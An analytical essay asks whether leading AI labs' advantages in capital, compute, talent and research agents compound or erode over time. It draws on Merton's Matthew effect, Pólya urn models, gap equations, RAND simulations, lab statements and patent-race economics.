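# Cumulative advantage among AI labs: whether capital, suppliers, talent and data keep a leading lab ahead

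## What cumulative advantage is and how a lead is measured

Cumulative advantage is a process in which being ahead now leads to faster gains later. Sociologists first described it among scientists and universities. Among companies that build advanced AI, the question is whether a lab that is three months ahead of its nearest rival today will be further ahead in two years.

A lab here means a company, or a division of one, that trains its own advanced general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with them. All of them need money from investors, because research costs more than sales bring in. They need chip makers and cloud companies to supply compute, the processing capacity used to train models, run experiments and serve customers. They also need researchers, who can change employers, and customers,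 whose use of a product may produce useful training data. Each of these groups has some reason to prefer the leading lab. If that preference helps the leader build its next model sooner, the lead helps to enlarge itself, which is called a reinforcing feedback loop.

A lead can also reinforce itself without outsiders, through research agents. These are AI systems that carry out parts of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A lab with slightly better agents may use them to build better ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes the argument that the labs with the most compute can run more of the best systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays fixed.

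### Merton's Matthew effect

The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, whether the two write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given".

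Unequal credit is more than a matter of fairness, because recognition also brings better facilities, which help produce the next result. Merton's "principle of cumulative advantage" for organisations is that research centres with a record of success receive far larger resources than centres without one, and their prestige then attracts a disproportionate share of the most promising students. Six American universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorates earned by future Nobel laureates.

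Those percentages don't establish cumulative advantage on their own, because six universities could produce the same pattern by picking the ablest applicants and teaching them no better than anyone else. It is similarly hard to tell whether an AI lab's lead attracted its strong researchers or resulted from their work.

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) defined cumulative advantage as a process in which gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Merton asked why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller University had only about a third of the American Nobel laureates rather than nearly all of them. He admitted that his answers were speculation. Gifted junior scientists may leave to avoid being overshadowed by senior colleagues. Even a rich university has some poorly funded departments, so a smaller one can concentrate its money on a single field and do better there.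 Governments may deliberately spread grants across institutions. He also warned against assuming that exponential growth seen over a short range will continue without limit, a caution that applies to AI charts too.

### The Pólya urn

Merton's account leaves out how strong the advantage has to be before one party ends up with everything. The Pólya urn, a much older model from probability theory, fills this gap. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles to a fixed value that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a standard result given at the start of *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014). The first few draws largely determine that value. If the balls are customers and the colours are labs, two identical labs can end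 up with a permanent 80–20 split through early luck alone.

In the plain urn, reinforcement is exactly proportional, so a lab with 60 percent of the customers has a 60 percent chance of winning the next one. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) treats the general case as a model of market competition. In its most common form, each competitor's chance of winning the next customer is proportional to its existing customer count raised to some power β, and small changes in β have large effects in the long run.

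| Power β | Chance that a lab with 60 of 100 customers wins the next | Long-run result for two equally good labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weaker than proportional) | 55% | Equal shares, whatever the start |
| 1 (proportional) | 60% | Stable shares, set by early luck |
| 2 (stronger than proportional) | 69% | One lab wins every customer from some point on |

When feedback is stronger than proportional, the larger the market is at the start, the less luck matters. Gottfried and Grosskinsky restate a theorem that gives the approximate odds for two otherwise equal competitors. With β at 2, a lab with 53 of the first 100 customers goes on to win the whole market about 85 percent of the time, while a lab with 530 of the first 1,000 wins it more than 99.9 percent of the time. If feedback is that strong, a lab with a small percentage lead will probably win a young market and almost certainly win a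 mature one.

All this assumes that the labs are equally good. If one is better, its share approaches 100 percent under proportional feedback instead of settling at a stable level. When feedback is weaker than proportional, the better lab gets a larger but limited share, and the limit depends heavily on β. Suppose one lab is 10 percent more attractive than the other at equal size. With β at 0.5 it ends with 55 percent of the market, and with β at 0.9 it ends with 72 percent. A modest difference in quality can therefore produce a lopsided market even when feedback is too weak to create a monopoly by itself. When feedback is stronger than proportional, the worse lab can win if it gets ahead early. The economist Brian Arthur used urns in the 1980s to explain how an inferior technology might capture a market, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

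The urn model is useful for classifying cases but not for predicting them. Nobody can observe β directly, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that real feedback functions can barely be measured. The model also leaves out imitation and assumes that balls never leave the urn, whereas customers can switch labs.

### The gap equation

Imitation needs a different model. Let x be the distance between leader and follower. Let a be the strength of reinforcement, meaning the yearly rate at which a lead enlarges itself, and let d be the rate of diffusion, at which the leader's methods reach rivals through publication, staff moves, imitation or copying. The simplest equation for the gap is

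dx/dt = (a − d)x

and its solution is exponential: x at time t equals the starting gap times e^((a − d)t). If a is larger than d the gap grows, however small it was to begin with. If a is smaller than d the gap closes, however large it was. The size of the lead today has no bearing on the direction.

In an invented example, four loops run through investors' money, compute, researchers and customers, each with a strength of 0.08 a year, and diffusion is 0.25. With a single loop, a − d is −0.17 and the gap halves in about four years. With all four, a is 0.32, and the gap grows about 7 percent a year and doubles in about ten years. Someone who examined the loops one at a time would correctly find each too weak to sustain a lead, but would be wrong about their combined effect. The margin is thin, though. With one loop removed, a falls to 0.24 and the gap shrinks by about 1 percent a year.

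Simple addition is a fairly big simplification, because loops also affect one another. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs of countries rather than labs, but the mechanics carry over. The model has separate equations for, among others, the gap in technology and the gap in deployment (how widely each side puts AI to work). Better technology leads to wider deployment, and wider deployment yields experience that improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful and each gap would fade if left alone, the pair of gaps grows only if the *product* of the two links' strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of fading.

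If both gaps fade at 0.25 a year, they widen only when the product of the two links exceeds 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Two links of 0.2 give 0.04, so the gaps close, while two links of 0.3 give 0.09, so they widen. If either link is zero, there is no loop, however strong the other link is. Multiplying the links seems closer to how a lab works than adding them, because investors' money does little for a leader's next model if there are no chips to buy.

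Diffusion may also get stronger as the gap widens, since a follower who is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap then levels off instead of growing forever. In the four-loop example, if d starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.01 for every unit of gap, the gap stops growing at seven units.

The other change is to add a constant c for advantages that have nothing to do with being ahead, such as a rich parent company:

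dx/dt = (a − d)x + c

Suppose a is only 0.08, d is 0.25, and the leader gains 0.6 units a year from its parent's money. The gap settles at 0.6 / 0.17, about 3.5 units, and stays there without compounding as long as the money continues. A lasting lead is therefore not evidence of cumulative advantage unless the lead itself is shown to produce further gains.

### Three measures of a lead

So far x has had no unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer. A *lag* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A *capability gap* is the difference between their levels on a capability scale at one moment. The third measure is the leader's *share* of revenue or compute.

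The usual capability scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining at least four benchmark scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a lab three months behind the leader trails by 3.5 points. If both labs doubled their pace to 28 points a year, a three-month lag would mean a gap of 7 points, and a 3.5-point gap would mean a lag of about six weeks.

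So over two years, the lab in the opening question could double its lead in points while its lead in calendar time stayed the same. Putting those points into the gap equation would give a − d of about 0.35 a year, which looks like strong reinforcement, even though the lead itself contributed nothing and both labs just sped up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes the same mechanism among countries, where an initial lead grows over time if growth itself accelerates.

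Using the trend line to convert a reported gap from months into points is risky. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, three months or about 7 points behind the most capable models overall. For the period since January 2026, it gives a gap of four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, however, a four-month gap should be less than 5 points. The figures probably differ because scores jump with each release, so the averages depend on when one takes the readings.

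The scores are also uncertain by about as much as the leads in question. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5 on the index, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is more than 6 points wide, so a three-month lead of 3.5 points can easily fall within it. The index also ranks only models that outsiders can test, so a lab that keeps its best model for its own research could be further ahead than its score suggests.

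Compute is a useful measure because it can be counted in dollars, but the lab that spends the most on it may not have the top index score. The comparison in Epoch AI's essay implies that OpenAI outspent Anthropic on compute in 2025, yet Anthropic held the top score the following June. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a lab with half its rival's compute would catch up in about two and a half years.

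The best measure depends on what it is used for. The capability gap matters most for research agents because it reflects how much better the leader's agents are today. The lag shows how long the leader can sell something that nobody else has. Shares of revenue and compute are better indicators of what a lab can put into its next model than of how good its current one is.

### Economies of scale and the three positions

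Cumulative advantage means that being ahead itself speeds up the leader's later gains, so a rival that matches the leader's present size can still fall further behind. This differs from economies of scale, which lower average cost as output rises for any firm, whether it reached that output first or last.

There are roughly three views of competition between labs, which can be stated in terms of the gap equation. Some people think leads compound (a exceeds d), and others think they erode (d exceeds a). A third group thinks scale alone explains why so few labs compete at the frontier. On this view, a is close to zero and the advantage comes from size, which a rival with enough money can match.

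*Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports the last view. It analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier, which leaves little for proprietary techniques to explain. But it doesn't show how labs got that compute, and someone who believes that leads compound would reply that earlier leads enabled labs to buy much of it.

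## The case that a lead compounds

In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic predicted to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds. Those years are nearly over, so the forecast can be checked against the record of who has led. People at three of the leading labs have since given versions of the argument behind the forecast.

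### How the loop works

The argument describes a feedback loop, usually starting with research agents. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic's model Claude now runs experiments inside the company, produces and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. If better agents do this work faster, the lab does more research each month and finishes its next model sooner. A better model attracts more customers and reassures investors, who then provide capital on better terms. The lab spends the money on compute and staff. The extra compute lets it run more agents and experiments, which makes the next model a better research agent still.

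Revenue has become much better able to fund compute in the past two years, at least at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* puts the company's revenue at $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, its spending on compute fell from 251 percent of sales to 48 percent. Compute spending therefore rose about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion a quarter, while revenue went from about two-fifths of that spending to about twice as much.

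Every large lab runs some version of this loop, so none of this yet shows that a lead compounds. People who think a lead does compound reply that a lab can use its newest model for its own research before anyone else can, and that the leader's newest model is the best one.

Suppose agents speed up research by 30 percent at the leader and by 20 percent at the follower. In a year the leader does research that would take the follower 13 months, so its lead grows by a month. The dispute is about whether that month widens the gap between the two labs' agents, in which case the lead grows by more than a month the following year, or the follower's agents catch up, in which case it grows by less.

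### What the labs claim, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic makes the claim most directly in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the passage Business Standard quotes, the company writes that each version of Claude helps build the next and that "the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains". It expects this to continuously speed up development and strengthen its leadership.

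Anthropic's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use Claude. In April 2026, the monthly value of this use, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, first exceeded the cost of its staff, excluding pay in shares. Between January and September, the value of this use rose more than 250-fold. But research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to use, and its speed is harder to measure. Anthropic also points out that its headcount grew a little over fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 86-fold. It credits Claude with part of the difference, though a booming market would produce a similar pattern.

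Anthropic has an obvious interest in being believed. Each of its seven founders intends to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is somewhat better evidence than a pitch deck, but Anthropic presents the claim about compounding as an opinion, using the words "we believe". Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate".

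OpenAI's version relies more on sales than on research agents. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a flywheel in which compute improves research, research improves products, products bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. It concludes that "the cycle compounds." In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, calls this the company's "compounding advantage." OpenAI needs vast sums for data centres, so it benefits if investors believe the spending will pay for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right about pulling away from smaller labs, but not about pulling away from each other.

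In the April 2026 podcast interview *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (20VC, 2026), the interviewer asked Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities or whether one or two will keep accelerating ahead. According to the transcript on the website Versolexis, Hassabis replied that the gap between the "three or four leading labs" and the rest "is starting to pull away", because coding and mathematics tools help to build the next generation of models.

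He then gives a separate reason. Familiar ideas are yielding less, he says, so labs that can invent new algorithms will have a bigger advantage over the next few years. That may well be true, but it is cumulative advantage only if being ahead makes a lab more inventive. A lab that simply has better researchers has a steady benefit, like the constant c in the gap equation. Hassabis also credits Google's research groups with about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, so he is predicting success for the kind of lab he runs. If models did become commodities, Google would also find it harder to charge for its own.

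His account of Google's recent history suggests the opposite. He says Google got back to the frontier by bringing its researchers together and pooling compute that it had been splitting between two or three versions of its biggest models. A company with enough resources could evidently catch up, at least at that stage.

### When a leader invests more than its rival

The urn and the gap equation leave out companies' choices about how much to spend. A follower that sees the leader pulling ahead could spend more. Economists use the term *increasing dominance* for the case in which the leader has the stronger incentive to invest, so the gap tends to widen even though both firms are free to respond.

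In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), Budd, Harris and Vickers study two competing firms whose efforts, together with luck, change the gap between them over time. Their central finding is that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profit.

An invented example shows why. Two labs with equally good models each earn $4 billion a year, because customers play them off against each other on price. If one lab is a step ahead, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. At two steps, the figures are $13 billion and $1 billion. Now suppose the gap is one step, and the next breakthrough will widen it to two if the leader makes it or close it if the follower does. The leader would earn $13 billion or $4 billion, so it has $9 billion a year at stake. The follower would earn $4 billion or $1 billion, so it has $3 billion a year at stake. The leader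 will therefore put more into making the breakthrough.

The $6 billion difference between the stakes equals the combined profit at two steps ($14 billion) minus the combined profit when the labs are level ($8 billion). If level labs instead earned $6 billion each, and a two-step gap gave the leader $9 billion and the follower $1 billion, the leader would have $3 billion at stake and the follower $5 billion, so the follower would try harder. Budd, Harris and Vickers also describe effects that can work against the tendency, so combined profit isn't the only factor.

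For AI labs, the condition depends on how much competition between equally good models reduces profits. If near-identical models force prices down towards cost, combined profit is low when the labs are level, so the leader has a stronger incentive to stay ahead. But if compute is so scarce that each lab can sell all it can serve at a good price, two level labs might both be very profitable. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic as struggling to secure enough compute, which suggests the second case is a real possibility.

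Athey and Schmutzler's *Investment and Market Dominance* (2001) reached a more general result for firms that repeatedly invest in lower costs or better quality. The leader extends its lead under two main conditions. Investment must be worth more to a firm that is already ahead, and each firm's investment must make investing less attractive to its rivals.

The first condition often holds because the same saving per query is worth more to a larger lab. Saving a tenth of a cent per query is worth $1 million a year to a lab that answers a billion queries a year and $10 million to one that answers ten billion. This economy of scale also gives the larger lab more reason to look for the next saving. The second condition is more doubtful for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been multiplying their spending on compute, so one lab's investment doesn't seem to be discouraging the other's, although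 a fast-growing market could hide such an effect.

Athey and Schmutzler also set out two exceptions. The leader may not pull away if its investments achieve less than the follower's, as happens when copying is cheaper than inventing. The result also isn't guaranteed when firms look far enough ahead. A follower that expects large future profits may accept losses for years to keep competing, which seems to describe several AI companies.

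### The RAND simulations

Sytsma's model of two competing economic blocs is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on compounding. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. T is the gap in technology, D the gap in deployment, and H the gap in hardware. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. In simplified notation, the equations are:

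dT/dt = sT + b × min(D, H)

dD/dt = rT − fD − k × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = mY − gH

The letter b is the rate of learning from deployment, and r is the rate at which better technology widens deployment. The first equation uses the smaller of D and H because only deployment that the hardware can support yields learning. If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the shortage holds it back with strength k. The deployment and hardware gaps fade at rates f and g when left alone. Y is the gap in income, and m is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware. When capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y equals T + D. When capital adjusts slowly, Y at first includes only 70 percent of that sum. Sytsma gives the leader a head start by adding constants to all three equations for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then letting them fade.

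The most important number is s, the rate at which an existing technology gap widens itself minus the rate at which diffusion narrows it. It is like a − d in the simple gap equation. Within Sytsma's ranges, any positive s makes the gaps grow in the long run, however weak the other links are.

The gaps can also grow when s is negative. One route is the loop between technology and deployment, if its two links are strong enough. The other goes through hardware. If hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps grow when

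b × m > u × (g − m)

where u is the rate at which the technology gap fades. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps both fade at 0.2 a year. With m at 0.05, the learning rate b has to exceed 0.6 for the lead to compound. With m at 0.1, b only has to exceed 0.2. Doubling the rate of reinvestment cuts the learning needed by two-thirds. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader instead of holding it back, because the richer side gets the hardware and learns from using it.

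Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The report counts a run as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. To get there from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output. Lowering the cut-off to 50 times adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that count as extreme.

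| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap shrinks | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Roughly 40 to 60 percent of runs reach the threshold, depending on the settings. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common within 20 years. It barely changes how many runs converge, which is consistent with the simple gap equation.

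Of the 2,024 runs that crossed the threshold, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive s. The other 82 crossed it by accumulation alone, 80 through hardware and only 2 through the loop between technology and deployment. That loop is seldom enough by itself because growing deployment runs into a shortage of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the driving force.

Runs with self-reinforcing technology also reach a 100-fold gap sooner. According to Sytsma's summary, their median time is about 10 years, although some take only three, compared with about 14.5 years for runs with accumulation alone.

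Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still change the outcome once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the accumulation cases, but in only 12 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and purchasing rules to limit where the leader's AI can spread. Its strongest version prevented that gap in 19 percent of the accumulation cases and in fewer than 1 percent of the self-reinforcing ones.

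Acting early generally helped. Against self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began while the gap was still small, and its success rate fell quickly after that. Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. Timing mattered less against accumulation, where strong denial worked about as well when it began somewhat later. The poor results against self-reinforcing technology also depend on the size of the policy Sytsma chose to simulate. Medium denial lowers s by 0.04 a year, but s can be as high as 0.50, so s stays positive in most of these runs whatever the follower does.

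### How much of this applies to labs

The headline percentages depend heavily on the range of s, which Sytsma drew uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 percent of the draws are positive, and the model assumes that the gap grows when s is positive. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive s reached the 100-fold threshold, compared with about 5 percent of those with a negative s. The 40 to 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how likely dominance is, and Sytsma doesn't present it as one.

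By the same arithmetic, the gap still grew in nearly half of the runs with a negative s, but in most of these it grew very slowly. In all the runs where the gap grew without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. Compounding this slow would be very hard to distinguish from a stable rivalry.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation. Software progress in AI doubles the effective amount of compute about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation. Multiplying 0.25, 0.5, 3 (the extra speed) and 1.4 gives about 0.53, which the report rounds down. If a tenth survived instead of a quarter, the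 limit would be 0.21, and only about 41 percent of draws would be positive. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. This might be true between two blocs for a while, but rival labs already have their own research agents.

The model's diffusion rate also looks too slow for labs. At the fastest rate Sytsma allows, half of a technology gap disappears in about 2.3 years. Hassabis, in the interview on Versolexis, says that open-source developers usually take about six months to work out and reimplement the leading labs' ideas. If half of a lab's technical advantage faded in six months, the rate would be about 1.4 a year, almost five times the model's maximum. The comparison is rough, since a rival can copy an idea without matching the leading lab's whole AI system. Still, the feedback from research agents would have to be much stronger than in most of Sytsma's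 runs to outpace copying at close to that speed.

Labs also fund hardware differently from the blocs in the model. A bloc builds hardware out of its own income, so a poorer follower falls behind in hardware too, but a lab with little revenue can raise money from investors or a wealthy parent company. Outside funding could weaken the hardware loop considerably, or strengthen it if investors all prefer the leader.

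Two other simplifications seem less damaging. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix that relaxes this, deployment adds less to output while people still do most of the work, so feedback loops through deployment are weaker at first, but the gaps can still grow. The model also holds every parameter constant for 20 years. If diffusion sped up as gaps widened, that would help the follower, but learning from deployment may become more valuable as AI improves, which would help the leader, so the net effect could go either way.

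The model's distinction between direct and indirect feedback carries over best. Revenue, hardware and deployment can sustain a lead but rarely produce an extreme one within 20 years, whereas a technology gap that directly enlarges itself usually does. The argument that one lab could soon become impossible to catch therefore depends mainly on research agents, even when its proponents describe the whole loop.

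### Why belief in compounding encourages racing

If leads compound, a month gained early is worth more than a month gained later. At a net growth rate of 0.3 a year, a one-month lead today becomes 1.8 months in two years and 4.5 months in five. If leads fade at the same rate, it shrinks to about half a month in two years and a week in five. A lab that expects its lead to compound has good reason to spend heavily to gain a month now, and to resist losing one to extra safety tests.

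Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down, but the company says in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. In his reading, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

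If a lead compounds, a lab that pauses alone falls further and further behind, while labs that pause together keep their relative positions. Believing that leads compound can therefore make someone both more supportive of a joint slowdown and less willing to pause first.

The same reasoning affects how a lab divides its resources. Safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, as The Indian Express reports from the prospectus. In a sample week in July, 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Someone who thinks leads compound would expect a shift of more compute to safety to reduce both today's progress and the later progress that would have built on it. Safety work that keeps research agents reliable might make up for that loss, but much safety work probably won't.

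Believing that a lead compounds is enough to make labs race, even if the belief is false. If two labs think the next year will decide the contest, both will hurry, and they may finish in the same relative positions having done less testing. Investors can make the belief partly true by moving their money to whichever lab is ahead. The pressure to hurry should be strongest when the labs are close together, since a follower that thinks it has already lost may give up or turn to a different market.

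Sytsma warns against using the simulations to justify aggressive competition, but also argues that waiting for certainty is itself a choice, and one that harms a follower if leads do compound. An unsure lab could easily decide to race just in case, but that could be just as irreversible a mistake as waiting, because racing risks more than money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

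## The case that leads erode

If leads erode, a three-month lead that a lab gains by rushing will matter little in a couple of years. People who take this view often start by arguing that methods are hard to keep secret. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep lowering the cost of entry.

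The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to avoid. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that adversaries can therefore match frontier capabilities within months.

Both essays are about whether governments can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which isn't quite the same as whether a lab can stay ahead. Their argument would hold even if a rival reached every milestone four months after the leader, but the leader would then never lose its lead. Their claim that training costs are insignificant also applies to well-funded organisations and states, while for many labs those costs are significant.

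Others argue more directly that leads are worth little. A Lawfare article on US-China military competition argues that a temporary lead in digital technology brings few rewards because rivals can easily copy or reverse-engineer it. The article concerns countries, but copying works in much the same way between companies. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", meaning whatever protects the top labs from competition. At least one recent case offers some support. Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding agents, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, and OpenAI drew roughly level within months. Labs use coding agents for their own research, so a lead in them should be more likely to reinforce itself than a lead in any other product.

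### Leapfrogging in research races

A follower that could catch up will try only if it thinks the attempt is worthwhile. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled this decision in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). In their simplest model, two firms compete for a patent, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its research experience. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the prize is large enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'. Under these assumptions, a head start of a single day makes the other firm give up immediately.

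The late starter gives up because it can foresee how the race would go. If both firms carried on, the early starter would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival. From then on the early starter would never quit, and the late starter would lose money by continuing. The late starter therefore has no reason to pay for research that it would later abandon, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the early starter's.

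The follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, or becoming the favourite. This can happen when research has several stages and luck partly determines who finishes the first one. The follower may then finish that stage before the leader, and the former leader may be the one to quit. AI research seems to have such stages. When OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), every lab had to learn a new set of methods. But OpenAI was already near the front when it opened that stage.

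Leapfrogging can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress late. In another of the paper's models, a firm can take one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower one step behind may catch up by taking two steps while the leader takes one, but a follower two steps behind drops out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is worth $20 billion, a single step costs $1 billion and a double step costs $3 billion. The leader has three steps to go and the follower has four. In the model's solution, the leader takes a double step with a probability of 57 percent, and the follower gives up with a probability of 89 percent. The follower draws level only if it takes a double step and the leader doesn't, which happens about 5 percent of the time. So leapfrogging is possible but rare in this example, and the threat of it mainly makes the leader spend more.

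The sooner labs learn what their rivals are doing, the closer a follower has to be to the leader to stay in the race. If they learn it immediately, any head start is decisive. Secrecy therefore helps both sides, because a leader that hides its methods is harder to copy, and a follower that hides its progress can get close before the leader reacts.

For AI labs, the most doubtful assumption is that the market can't support two competitors. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if both could make a profit by continuing to the end, the follower would stay in whatever the leader did. The lab with the second-best model can still sell it, and no patent ends the contest. A small lead should therefore deter a rival much less than in their model. The result for a follower two steps behind may be more relevant to small labs, especially those without a rich parent company.

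### Why a leader may try less hard

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new invention than a newcomer would, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Imagine that the leading lab earns $8 billion a year from its current models and a newcomer earns nothing. A new kind of AI system would earn $10 billion a year for whichever lab builds it first and make the old models worthless. If the leader is going to build it anyway, finishing a month sooner would earn it about $170 million more, a twelfth of the $2 billion difference between the new system's yearly earnings and the old models'. The newcomer would gain about $830 million by finishing a month sooner.

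But the leader also risks losing its $8 billion if the newcomer gets there first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a leader may have good reason to prevent this by making the invention itself. Their model assumes that research has a predictable outcome. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum analysed a race in which the timing of the discovery is uncertain. Either lab ends up with nothing if the other wins, but only the leader earns money while both are still trying, so it is in less of a hurry and invests less than the newcomer.

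Reinganum's result applies to inventions big enough to make the old product more or less obsolete. With a smaller improvement, the newcomer would share the market instead of taking it over. The leader may then try harder because, as Budd, Harris and Vickers argued, firms that share a market on equal terms often earn less in total than a single dominant one.

The replacement effect is probably weak between labs that mainly sell AI models. Their current models will be out of date within months whatever they do, so they have little to protect by waiting. The effect fits better where AI threatens an older business. Google, for example, earns much of its money from search advertising, and could lose some of it if people ask chatbots instead of searching. That risk might have made Google slower to release a chatbot, though it has since returned to the frontier.

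### Inventing faster and copying methods

The patent models do not explain how a follower with far fewer resources would catch up. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay examines this for labs with about a tenth of the frontier labs' compute. Anthropic, for instance, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To compete, such labs have to get more out of each unit of compute. They can invent better methods sooner than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only the first can take them past the frontier, although catching up would make it easier to overtake later.

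Scarce compute gives small labs a strong reason to look for savings. They can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them less. DeepSeek has developed several widely noticed techniques, including one that reduces the memory a model needs and another that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). However, testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute. Some inventions also help large labs more than small ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a larger fraction of compute as the amount of training grows. Epoch AI concludes that labs with plenty of compute are, if anything, likely to invent faster.

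Followers seem to have done better at copying. Several labs produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. The true lag would be longer, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement.

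Copying can work even when the leader reveals very little. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold's average accuracy score was about 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and it seems to have used around half the training compute. Just knowing that something can be done may be a large part of what a follower needs, because it justifies serious effort on one approach.

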